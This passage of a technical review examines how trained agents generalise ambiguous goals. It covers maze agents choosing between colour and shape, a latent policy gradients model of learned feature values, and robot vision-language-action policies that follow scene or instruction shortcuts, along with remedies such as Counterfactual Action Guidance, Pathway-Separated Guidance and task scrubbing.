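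An agent may also step on an object just because it is in the way. To measure how often this happens, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object in about 20% of runs, so they treat reaching an object first in 80% of runs as a full preference for it.

Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, and a few had no preference. But when the test line was green instead of red, many of the same agents chose it. This is hard to explain by a simple preference for yellow, since a green line is no more yellow than a red one.

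### Red and green make yellow

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's proposed explanation is that an agent doesn't receive "yellow" as a single feature. A digital image stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. Against a black background, the objects appear in the three colour channels as follows.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
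|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training target) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |
| Blue line | Nothing | Nothing | Line |

An agent can find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and it earns the same reward whichever it uses. If it uses only the green channel, it cannot see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An observer would conclude that it prefers colour to shape, even though it saw only one of the two objects.

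The maze backgrounds could explain why red and green test lines gave such different results. The original textures contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue, which can make an object easier to detect in one channel than in another. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the textures with black and trained 100 new agents, the results for the red and green lines looked much more alike. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green one, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

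If reliance on a channel explains the choice of the gem, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. A regression across the 100 agents supported this. The choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in how often they chose the gem (R² = 0.56). Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer relationship.

Shape probably explains some of the rest. Many agents preferred a green line to a yellow gem, although the two are equally bright in the green channel. An agent that relied on that channel and ignored shape should have little preference between them. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned both color and shape, and that shape had more influence.

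Another experiment fits Ramanauskas and Şimşek's explanation less well. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one channel shows the target, and expected the ambiguity to disappear. But when the agents could choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each, and the researchers say they can't explain why. The same agents chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80% of the time, which is more than a full preference should produce. The researchers suggest that the agents may have been avoiding the unfamiliar lines as if they were walls. If some agents avoid green, they might also avoid yellow, which contains green, and this could help explain the even split. The experiment didn't test whether they do.

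### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving efficiently. An agent that relied on the blue channel would behave this way, because a yellow line contains no blue, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek didn't establish that Agent-439 does this. Two other agents didn't prefer the white line to a yellow one, as though they ignored blue. Another did worse than random movement when both lines had a single-channel colour.

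They found these cases by searching more than 11,000 scores for unusual values, so we would expect them to find some. But each score comes from 1,000 mazes, so a strong preference is unlikely to be due to chance in testing. The agents differed even though all 512 had the same task, reward and training method, so a test of one agent may not describe another trained the same way.

Image classifiers vary in a similar way. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a test from research on how children learn words. The researchers showed a network a picture of an object, then one object of the same shape and another of the same colour, and recorded which of the two it matched to the first. They tested 15 copies of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a different seed for each copy.

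On one set of pictures, the copies chose the shape match 62.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points across copies. On a second set, the average was 95.8% and the standard deviation 3.7 points. The copies classified ordinary photographs almost equally well, and the small differences in accuracy didn't predict how strongly a copy favoured shape. That preference also rose and fell during training.

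### Twelve objects and 298 agents

A 2026 study that introduced a method called *latent policy gradients* varied the objects instead of the seed. Its 12 target objects combined three colours (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Some agents trained to reach a single object in 8 × 8 mazes, while others had a second stage of training with a new target. Some also trained with a distractor in the maze. The study trained 298 agents, each with one random seed.

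For the tests, the researchers added green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. The resulting four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. Each agent faced every pair in a separate test environment.

The researchers summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. Each object gets a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent chooses one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the remaining quarter. Excluding near-ties, the scores identified the preferred object with 89.73% accuracy. Most of the agents' choices in unfamiliar mazes therefore fitted a stable ranking of objects.

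Shape usually outweighed colour in these rankings, but not always. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The researchers describe this as a difference in *salience*, meaning how strongly a feature that was part of a target drives an agent's later choices. The cross was the most salient feature, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, was the least. Agents trained on black targets went by shape.

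Preferences from the first stage often persisted after retraining. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. The blue diamond was absent in the second stage, so the agent never lost reward by going to it.

The outcome was different when the two targets shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. It already went to red objects, so it could succeed in the second stage without learning much about the new shape. Reversing the order of the targets changed the final preferences in cases like this, but had little effect when the targets had no features in common.

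The researchers trained each agent with one seed, so any individual case could be an outlier like Agent-439. The averages are more reliable because each feature appears in many different training sequences. The researchers argue that this variety partly makes up for the lack of repeated seeds.

### How the model assigns values

Latent policy gradients is a method for predicting an agent's preferences from the sequence of objects it trained on. It simulates training with 10 adjustable numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million:

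1. A list φ describes each object. It has one entry for each of the 10 colours and shapes, with a 1 for the two features the object has and a 0 for the rest.
2. The simulated agent has 10 adjustable numbers w and gives an object the value v = φ·Sw. The saliency matrix S sets how much each feature counts, and it can also let training on one feature affect the value of another.
3. The probability that the agent goes to an object is proportional to e^v. Going to neither object has a value of 0.
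4. Training adjusts w to increase p + τh(p), where p is the probability of going to the target. The entropy h(p) is highest when p is one half, so the second term stops the values from growing without limit.

When there is no distractor, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), and the gradient of this objective with respect to w is

(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

Everything before Sᵀφ is a single number, so training always moves w along the direction Sᵀφ. It stops when v = 1/τ. If w starts at zero, training on a target φ therefore gives any other object φ′ the value

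v(φ′) = τ⁻¹ φ′·SSᵀφ / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

An object's value depends on which features it shares with the target and how salient they are.

Suppose the target is a red mug, shape has a saliency of 2, colour has a saliency of 1, and no feature affects another. If τ = 0.2, training raises the value of the red mug to 1/0.2 = 5. The vector Sᵀφ has a 1 for red and a 2 for mug, so its squared length is 1² + 2² = 5. A blue mug, which shares only the shape, has a value of 5 × 4/5 = 4. A red bowl, which shares only the colour, has a value of 5 × 1/5 = 1. Shape has twice the saliency but contributes four times the value, because saliency affects both how fast a number in w changes and how much that number adds to the value. The agent chooses the blue mug over the red bowl with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹), or about 95%.

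The same arithmetic shows how an earlier target can persist. Suppose this agent now trains on a red bowl. The bowl already has a value of 1 because it is red, so training has to add only 4. One fifth of that goes to red and four fifths to bowl.

| Training | Red | Mug | Bowl | Red mug in total | Red bowl in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug only | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Red bowl only | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
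| Red mug, then red bowl | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 5 |

Red ends up with a higher value than either target alone would give it, and the new shape with a lower one, as in the experiments. In this simplified example, the retrained agent would also choose the red mug over the red bowl about 69% of the time, even though its most recent training rewarded only the bowl.

A distractor changes the direction of learning. In the model, features of the target gain value in proportion to 1 − p_g, where p_g is the probability of going to the target. Features of the distractor lose value in proportion to p_d, the probability of going to the distractor. The value of a feature that both objects share changes in proportion to the difference, 1 − p_g − p_d, which is the probability of going to neither. Once the agent always goes to one of the two, that value stops changing. With a blue mug next to the red one,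 "mug" soon stops gaining value, while "red" keeps gaining and "blue" loses. This is a gradual version of ruling out a reading with a well-chosen distractor.

### How well the model predicts

The researchers used the agents' observed choices to estimate S, τ and a common starting value for w, a total of 57 numbers for all 298 agents. They measured the mismatch between predicted and observed choices with a loss that is zero for perfect predictions.

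| Basis for the prediction | Loss |
|---|---|
| Equal chances of either object or neither | 0.368 |
| The model, using only the last training stage | 0.204 |
| The model, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| The full model | 0.151 |
| Best fit to each agent's own choices, adding feature values | 0.125 |
| Best fit to each agent's own choices, with a separate value for each object | 0.092 |

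The first training stage clearly matters for prediction, but knowing the order of the stages adds little on average. The full model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs that weren't near-ties, or 79.0% when the researchers excluded attempts that reached neither object. Its loss on held-out training sequences was almost as low, at 0.153.

The model also worked for kinds of training it hadn't been fitted to. When fitted only to agents trained without distractors, it predicted the choices of agents trained with them with a loss of 0.154, compared with 0.366 for assuming equal chances. It needed no extra parameters for this, because a distractor is just another option in the choice formula. When fitted only to agents with a single training stage, it predicted the choices of agents with two stages less well, with a loss of 0.185, but still far better than assuming equal chances.

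The formula assumes linearity: an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. A red mug and a blue bowl together must therefore have the same total value as a red bowl and a blue mug, so the model can't represent an agent that pursues red mugs and blue bowls but avoids red bowls and blue mugs. The last two rows of the table show that, even in this setting, giving each object its own value fits the choices better than adding up feature values. The researchers note that the assumption may fail for goals that don't break down so neatly into features. "Beside the bowl" is a likely example, because it describes a relation between two objects.

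The saliency matrix records that crosses drove choices more strongly than diamonds in these mazes, but it does not explain why. Someone using new objects or a different network would have to train some agents and observe them before the model could predict anything.

### Why colour wins in one maze and shape in another

Most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's first agents chose colour over shape, but the agents in the latent policy gradients study more often chose shape. The two results don't conflict, because "colour" and "shape" mean different things in the two experiments. Yellow overlaps with both red and green in the image data, so an agent trained on yellow can recognise part of that colour in one test object and miss another object entirely. In the latent policy gradients study, red, green and blue each use a separate channel, so they don't overlap.

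The preference for shape in that study is also an average over a particular set of objects. The fitted model assigns shapes strengths from 1.4 (hollow diamond) to 8.9 (cross), and colours strengths from 1.6 (black) to 4.8 (blue). Blue and red (4.5) are both stronger than the diamond (3.5). If the researchers had used only diamonds, they would probably have reported that colour outweighs shape. The studies also used different networks, image sizes and backgrounds, and replacing the background alone changed Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results.

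Results for image classifiers are similarly mixed. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), networks trained on images in which two features predicted the label equally well mostly learned one of them, favouring colour over shape and shape over texture. The neglected feature was sometimes harder to decode from the trained network than from an untrained one. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports that three types of network strongly preferred colour on a dataset of simple shapes, but that no cue was as dominant on a dataset of faces. The ImageNet networks that Ritter and colleagues tested favoured shape over colour. Other research has found that ImageNet networks favour texture over shape. According to *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), later work argues that this bias varies with the architecture, the training and, for vision-language models, the language input.

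A more general explanation is based on how easily a network can extract each feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this a feature's *availability* and distinguishes it from how well the feature predicts the right answer. In its experiments, networks relied on easily available features more than the best possible classifier would, and sometimes relied on a more available feature over a more predictive one. An agent can therefore follow a salient cue even when the intended feature is more predictive in the training data.

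One thing that makes a feature available is how much it changes the raw image. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a test with handwritten digits in which 90% of the low digits were red and 90% of the high ones were green. Colour accounted for about 25% of the variation in the pixel data, and networks learned it early in training. This fits the weak effect of black targets in mazes with black walls, where being black does little to make an object stand out.

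### Agents that are told what to fetch

An agent that receives a goal can face the same ambiguity. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, trained agents in a simulated 3D room to follow one-word instructions. Each room contained two objects, and the agent earned reward for bumping into the one that matched the word. Some words named shapes regardless of colour, and others named colours regardless of shape. A few invented words could have named either. "Dax", for instance, always went with a black pencil, and the agent never saw any other pencil or black object.

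In the test, the agent received the instruction "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. Its choice depended on the other words it was learning. Agents that learned 8 colour words and no shape words chose by colour. So did agents that learned 8 of each, and Hill and colleagues suggest this is because colour is directly available in the pixels. Agents that learned 20 shape words and no colour words chose by shape. Hill and colleagues argue that ImageNet networks likewise prefer shape mainly because of their training data, since many more of ImageNet's categories depend on shape than on colour. Their results come from the best 5 of 16 training runs, so they may understate how much agents vary between seeds.

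This is good evidence that the central finding from the mazes also applies to agents with a specified goal. The goal fitted two readings, and the agent's learned biases decided which one it followed. It is also a reason not to assume that any particular ranking of features carries over. An agent that trains on many goals learns which features tend to matter across them. A robot that has often had to tell mugs from bowls but never red from blue would probably treat "red mug" as a request for a mug.

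The results on retraining are harder to extend to VLAs. A VLA's pretraining is also a first stage that could shape which feature it follows later. But the latent policy gradients study covered at most two stages and used a small network that started from random weights and learned by trial and error. Robots often learn from demonstrations instead, and their second stage may involve many tasks at once.

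An instruction gives an agent a cue that the maze agents never had, and this cue competes with what the agent can see. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports tests of two families of vision-language-action models (VLAs) in scenes where the arrangement of objects already indicated the task, making the instruction redundant. One training recipe produced a policy that ignored the instruction, while the other produced one that still used it but failed in two fifths of its episodes when the instruction and the arrangement called for different tasks.

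## Policies that act without grounding the instruction

A VLA can put the right mug beside the bowl without linking the words "red mug" to anything in the camera image. If each training scene came with only one task, the robot could recognise the scene and do that task. If each object always stood in the same spot, the robot could recognise the words and reach for that spot.

A policy takes a *scene shortcut* when it does the task usually done in a scene, regardless of the instruction. It takes an *instruction shortcut* when it goes to where the named object stood in training, even if the object is now somewhere else. If the goal could be either the object or its place, a policy using the instruction shortcut pursues the place.

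Suppose a robot learned to fetch a red mug in one kitchen and a jar of honey in another, where the honey was always at the back of the table. Someone now puts the honey at the front of the table in the first kitchen and asks for it. If the robot relies on a scene shortcut, it picks up the mug, because that is what it learned to fetch in this kitchen. If it relies on an instruction shortcut, it reaches for the back of the table, because that is where it learned to go when asked for honey. It gets the honey only if it grounds the word by using it to find the jar in the current scene.

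### Why ignoring the instruction costs so little

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses information theory to explain why training on demonstrations allows the scene shortcut. Let v be the current camera image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. I(a; ℓ | v) is the information that the instruction adds about the action once the image is known, and H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty that remains about the instruction.

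1. Information is mutual: whatever the instruction reveals about the action, the action reveals about the instruction. So I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a).
2. The uncertainty H(ℓ | v, a) can't be negative, so I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).
3. I(a; ℓ | v) is also the gap between the lowest training loss a policy can reach from images alone and the lowest it can reach from images and instructions. A policy that ignores the instruction therefore gives up at most H(ℓ | v).

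The loss here is the average negative log-probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrated action. The next table gives the limit for a few mixes of tasks.

| Tasks demonstrated in a scene | Most that ignoring the instruction can cost |
|---|---|
| One | 0 bits |
| Two, in 95% and 5% of demonstrations | 0.29 bits |
| Two, equally often | 1 bit |
| Ten, equally often | 3.32 bits |

Even these figures overstate how strongly training pushes the policy to use the instruction, because they apply to the start of an episode. Once the arm has moved towards the honey, the image shows which task is under way, and the instruction adds little for the rest of the demonstration.

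The same inequality covers the instruction shortcut if we swap the roles. Let p be the named object's location. Given the instruction ℓ, p adds at most H(p | ℓ) bits of information about the action. If the honey was in the same place in every demonstration, this bound is 0, and a policy loses nothing by going to that place without looking for the honey.

The inequality limits only what a model can learn from the demonstrations. A pretrained model may already link "honey" to honey, and the inequality does not imply that later training must destroy that link. The limit can also be loose in practice. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two large collections of real robot recordings and reached an action loss of 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. The loss without instructions is about 60% higher, so the instructions did help, although they call the two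 losses comparable.

### Taking the instruction away

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites. Each scene in the Spatial, Object and Long suites has one task, while ten tasks share a scene in the Goal suite.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three VLAs (OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and its successor π0.5) without giving them an instruction. Lian and colleagues trained a model that never received instructions.

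| Model | Success with instructions | Without: average | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 83.2% | 98.2% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 28.0% | 26.8% | 15.6% | 3.4% |
| Model trained without instructions | 96.5% (trained with them) | 71.4% | 90.2% | 99.6% | 86.0% | 9.8% |

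Without the instruction, three of the four models score about 10% on the Goal suite, which is what a policy would score if it did the same one of the ten tasks every time. But on the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT does as well without the instruction as with it. A high LIBERO score is therefore weak evidence that a policy uses language, except on Goal.

π0 looks better by this test, since it fails without its instructions. But needing the words isn't the same as grounding them. A policy with an instruction shortcut would also fail without them, because it would have no cue for where to go.

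The pattern also appears outside LIBERO. On 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, Lian and colleagues measured 44.6% success for a model trained without instructions and 47.8% for one trained with them. The gap is small enough to be due to chance.

Nonsense instructions have more mixed effects. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the nouns in LIBERO instructions with random ones. π0.5 still did the usual task in 96.6% of attempts on the Object suite and 81.5% on Goal. When a random sentence replaced the whole instruction, those rates fell to 64.9% and 11.7%. So wording does affect the policy, even in scenes where it could do the task without an instruction.

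### A new request in a familiar scene

A stronger test asks for something else that the robot could do in the same scene. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark called LIBERO-CF for this, with 50 new tasks in LIBERO's scenes and 50 attempts per task. They recorded whether the gripper touched the object named in the new instruction and whether it touched the target of the scene's original task. (It can touch both in one attempt.)

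| Model | Touched the named object | Touched the old target | Did the new task | Did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The robots carried out the wrong task competently, so clumsiness isn't the main cause of these failures. Removing the old target from 15 of the scenes raised the average touch rate for the named object from 39.0% to 64.4% and success from 20.0% to 40.0%. Some of that gain might come from having one fewer object to choose from. Even without the old target, OpenVLA-OFT touched the named object in only 31.9% of attempts.

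Fang and colleagues set out three identical cups for a physical robot arm and trained its policy, π0.5, on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one demonstration for each of the others. The robot took the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when asked for the left one, and in 7 of 10 when asked for the right one.

They saw the same thing with sequences. A robot that had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray often went on to the banana when told only to put the apple there. It also often started with the apple when told to start with the banana. This is a particular problem for subgoals, because a robot that completes the familiar sequence will go past any subgoal that ends partway through it.

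Jiang and colleagues changed only the target in the instruction and tested two VLAs and two world-action models (policies that also learn to predict how the scene will change). All four headed for the old target in 86.5 to 98.3% of trials on LIBERO's Object suite. On physical robots, π0.5 did so in 80.8% of trials, and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, in 94.2%. Yet simple readouts could identify the newly requested object from the networks' internal states. The information was present but usually didn't control the movement, as with image codes that contain an object's position but give it little weight.

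### Where the gripper first closes

If a robot goes to the wrong object, either shortcut could be to blame. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated them by recording where the gripper first closed. They tested six VLAs on five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite, with two changes:

- *Moved object.* They swapped the requested object with another one and kept the instruction.
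- *New request.* They left the scene alone and asked for a different object in it. They chose cases in which the object's current place, its place in training and the place of the scene's usual target were all different.

Moving the object shows whether a policy can find it. If the policy returns to the old place, it could be following either the scene or the words, and giving it a new request shows which.

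| Model | Episodes per test | Moved object: closed on the object | Closed at its old place | New request: closed at the scene's usual target | Closed at the requested object's training place | Closed on the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 0 | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
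| π0-FAST | 200 | 0 | 199 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 42 | 121 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA show the scene shortcut. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 show the instruction shortcut. π0 did so badly without instructions because it used the words to look up a place. Only π0.5 ever reached a moved object, in about a fifth of the episodes.

The result for π0.5 seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues, who found that it nearly always went to the scene's usual target. This may be partly because the suite's ten targets share just two places in training. If the requested object and the scene's usual target had the same training place, the instruction shortcut leads to the same object as the scene shortcut and can be mistaken for it. Jiang and colleagues tested every alternative object in each scene, including these cases, whereas Zhang and colleagues left them out. The two teams may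 also have used differently trained copies of the model.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence for the instruction shortcut in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*. They changed instructions and scenes in 381 trials with π0.5 and compared each movement with the demonstrations. In 69% of trials, the robot repeated the original task, switched to another demonstrated task or mixed the two. It followed the changed request at least approximately in 27%, and its movements were incoherent in 4%.

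A policy with an instruction shortcut can still adjust its movements to what it sees. When Chen and colleagues shifted the target by 10 cm, π0.5 followed it. When they swapped two objects and also shifted them, it went to the wrong object, at its shifted position, in all nine trials. The policy used the instruction to choose a rough location and vision to guide the gripper to whatever object was there.

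How far a target is moved matters for the same reason. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, π0.5 reached every target moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those moved 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those moved farther.

Policies can succeed even when the target object is masked. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) covered the target in the camera images, varying how much was hidden and for how much of the attempt. π0.5 succeeded in 93.4% of attempts, compared with 97.2% without masking. Some masks left part of the object visible, but results this close to normal suggest that the policy relies heavily on where objects are usually placed.

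### Two routes from the words to the arm

π0.5 might return to an object's old place because it can't find the object in the image, or because it finds the object and goes elsewhere anyway. To investigate, Zhang and colleagues looked at the network's *attention*. A VLA divides images into patches and instructions into word pieces, and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. Attention is the mechanism by which one token draws information from others, giving more weight to some than to others.

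When a wine bottle was moved, the share of attention that π0.5 directed from the bottle's name to the image patches showing it rose from 0% to 30%. Averaged over nine moved objects, this attention was 6.4 times the average across the image, while in π0 and π0-FAST it stayed close to that average. The models already differed in this way before training on LIBERO, so the difference comes from their earlier training on other data.

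Information about the word "butter" can reach the part of π0.5 that plans movements in two ways:

- The *grounding pathway* goes through the image. Image patches draw information from the words, which makes the patches showing butter stand out. The movement tokens then read those patches and can pick up where the butter is now.
- The *direct pathway* skips the image. The movement tokens read the words themselves. The word "butter" contains no position, so all this route can add about where to go is what training has attached to the word, such as the spot where the butter always stood.

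Someone asked for the butter in their own kitchen has the same choice between looking for it and reaching for the shelf where it is always kept. The two approaches give different results only if somebody has moved the butter.

Zhang and colleagues blocked each pathway in turn by preventing the relevant tokens from attending to the words. They ran 200 episodes with moved objects for each condition.

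| Pathway blocked in π0.5 | First closed on the moved object | First closed at its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

(The baseline is 29 instead of 42 because this count leaves out two tasks in which the moved object stood where other targets had stood in training. Those tasks still count towards completions, which is why there can be more completions than reaches.)

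Blocking the grounding pathway eliminated every reach for the butter, which shows that π0.5 was using that information when it found the butter. Blocking the direct pathway more than doubled the number of reaches. The same instruction therefore drives the arm both towards the butter and towards the old place, and the second effect is usually stronger.

In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway blocked. This shows that the block doesn't damage the policy's ability to move. Ordinary tests miss the problem because both pathways lead to the butter when it is in its usual place.

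Another experiment fed the two pathways different instructions. The image patches received the scene's original instruction, which asked for orange juice, but the movement tokens received the instruction for a second object. In 16 of 50 episodes, the gripper went to where that second object had been during training. It never went there when the movement tokens received the original instruction or none.

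Blocking the direct pathway didn't help π0, which returned to the old place in 198 of 200 episodes. Its attention hadn't followed the moved objects either, so it probably had no grounding that blocking the pathway could bring out. π0 and π0.5 make the same mistake for different reasons, so a remedy that works for one may not help the other.

### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Fang and colleagues proposed a remedy called Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), which works while the robot is running and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. At each step, the system predicts one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

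a_CAG = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

Suppose the old target is on the left. Without an instruction, the policy would move 10 cm left. If asked for something on the right, it would still move 6 cm left, because the instruction shifts the movement only 4 cm right. With ω = 1.5, the robot moves 4 cm left (−10 + 1.5 × 4 = −4). With ω = 3, it moves 2 cm right. Large values of ω make movements less accurate, so Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relies more on the scene.

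In the simplest version, the prediction without an instruction comes from the same VLA with the instruction left out. A second version uses a separate policy trained on images alone, which nearly doubles the memory needed. On LIBERO-CF, the rate at which π0.5 touched the named object rose from 30.8% to 40.5% with the simple version and 46.3% with the separate policy. Success rose from 13.2% to 16.8% and 21.7%, respectively.

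Even with the better version, the robot touched the old target in 52.2% of attempts. On the physical arm, it still took the middle cup in 7 of 10 trials when asked for the left one. OpenVLA-OFT's success rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%, probably because CAG has almost nothing to amplify when the instruction has almost no effect.

CAG strengthens every effect the instruction has on the policy's actions. That makes sense when the problem is a scene shortcut, because the instruction then has too little influence. But it can make an instruction shortcut worse, because in that case the instruction itself leads the arm to the wrong place. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 reached a moved can of alphabet soup in 21 of 50 episodes on its own but in only 5 with CAG. Most of the other grasps landed on the butter now in the soup's old place.

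### Amplifying one pathway and suppressing the other

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), handles the two effects of the instruction separately. π0.5 plans a short series of movements by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in small steps. Call the adjustment at one step u. PSG calculates u three times: normally, with the main camera's patches unable to read the object names, and with the movement tokens unable to read the instruction. Comparing these gives g, the grounding pathway's contribution, and d, the direct pathway's contribution. PSG then uses

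u′ = u + 5g − d

Suppose the butter is now on the right, and the grounding pathway shifts a movement 2 cm to the right while the direct pathway shifts it 4 cm to the left. Together, they shift it 2 cm to the left, and CAG would enlarge that leftward shift. PSG adds another 10 cm to the right and cancels the direct pathway's 4 cm shift to the left.

PSG needs no training and no outside information about object locations, but it makes each round of planning about 50% slower. The next table compares PSG with the simple version of CAG in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The new requests come from LIBERO-PRO, another set of altered LIBERO tasks, and from three of LIBERO-CF's suites.

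| Test of π0.5 | Unmodified | With CAG | With PSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved objects, Object suite: reached first | 22.0% | 26.6% | 52.6% |
| Moved objects, Object suite: success | 16.6% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| Moved objects, three suites: success | 31.7% | 29.6% | 44.7% |
| New requests, LIBERO-PRO: success | 29.6% | 32.1% | 34.3% |
| New requests, LIBERO-CF: success | 12.3% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| Original LIBERO tasks: success | 96.7% | 87.7% | 95.2% |

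PSG's advantage is large for moved objects and small for new requests. PSG also reduces performance on the original tasks only slightly, while CAG reduces it by nine points. Fang and colleagues found that CAG preserved performance on familiar tasks, but they tested it on a physical arm with ten trials per instruction.

With PSG, about half of the attempts in the Object suite still start with a grasp in the wrong place, and 59% fail overall. PSG can only strengthen grounding that a policy already has, and its success depends largely on the object. The unmodified policy never reached the moved milk in 50 episodes, whereas PSG reached it in 46. PSG made no difference for the barbecue sauce, whose name drew no more attention to the sauce than the names of other objects did. It also didn't help π0, which reached moved objects in 6 of 500 episodes.

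For targets moved more than 30 cm, PSG raised reaching from 24% to 50%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced g with a push towards the object's true position, reaching rose to 81%, but success was only 18%. Getting the gripper to the right object therefore solves only part of the problem at that distance.

### Making the scene a less reliable cue in training

Other remedies change the training so that it never favors the shortcut. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, studied policies that learned two tasks, each always shown with its own visual cue, such as a camera angle or a background. In the test, they paired each instruction with the other task's cue and counted how often the robot attempted the task that matched the cue.

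Their method, *task scrubbing*, trains a small classifier to identify the task from the visual features, while training the visual part of the policy to produce features that cause the classifier to misidentify the task.

| Model and cue | Followed the cue: before → after | Success with crossed cues: before → after | Success with familiar pairs: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, camera angle | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
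| π0.5, camera angle | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| SmolVLA, camera angle | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| π0, background | 100% → 0% | 0% → 62% | 94% → 85% |
| π0.5, background | 100% → 39% | 0% → 39% | 97% → 57% |
| SmolVLA, background | 0% → 0% | 5% → 86% | 98% → 95% |

The averages for π0.5 with the camera angle combine two different outcomes. Scrubbing worked in two of three training runs, but in the third the robot still followed the cue about 90% of the time. SmolVLA had the same data as the others but never followed the cue, even before scrubbing. It also rarely completed the right task. Replacing its pretrained vision-language model with a different one produced shortcuts. Pretraining therefore affects which cue a policy follows when the demonstrations are consistent with more than one, just as learning biases did in the maze agents.

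Despite its name, the method doesn't remove the cue, since simple readouts could still identify the task from the visual features after training. Gerigk and colleagues think it works because the visual features keep shifting during training, so the words are a steadier guide to the task. They also tried penalising the policy directly for attending to the image. This made the internal representations far more responsive to language, but π0 still followed the cue in 68% of the crossed trials.

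These tests involve only two tasks. The scrubbing strength also needs tuning for each model, and Gerigk and colleagues tuned it partly on success with crossed cues, which someone with only the original data couldn't measure. The tests never separated an object from its usual place, so they don't show whether a scrubbed policy grounds the instruction or has replaced a scene shortcut with an instruction shortcut.

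That exchange is a real possibility, as results for LangForce suggest. Lian and colleagues designed this training method to reward action representations that help predict the instruction better than the image alone does:

log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

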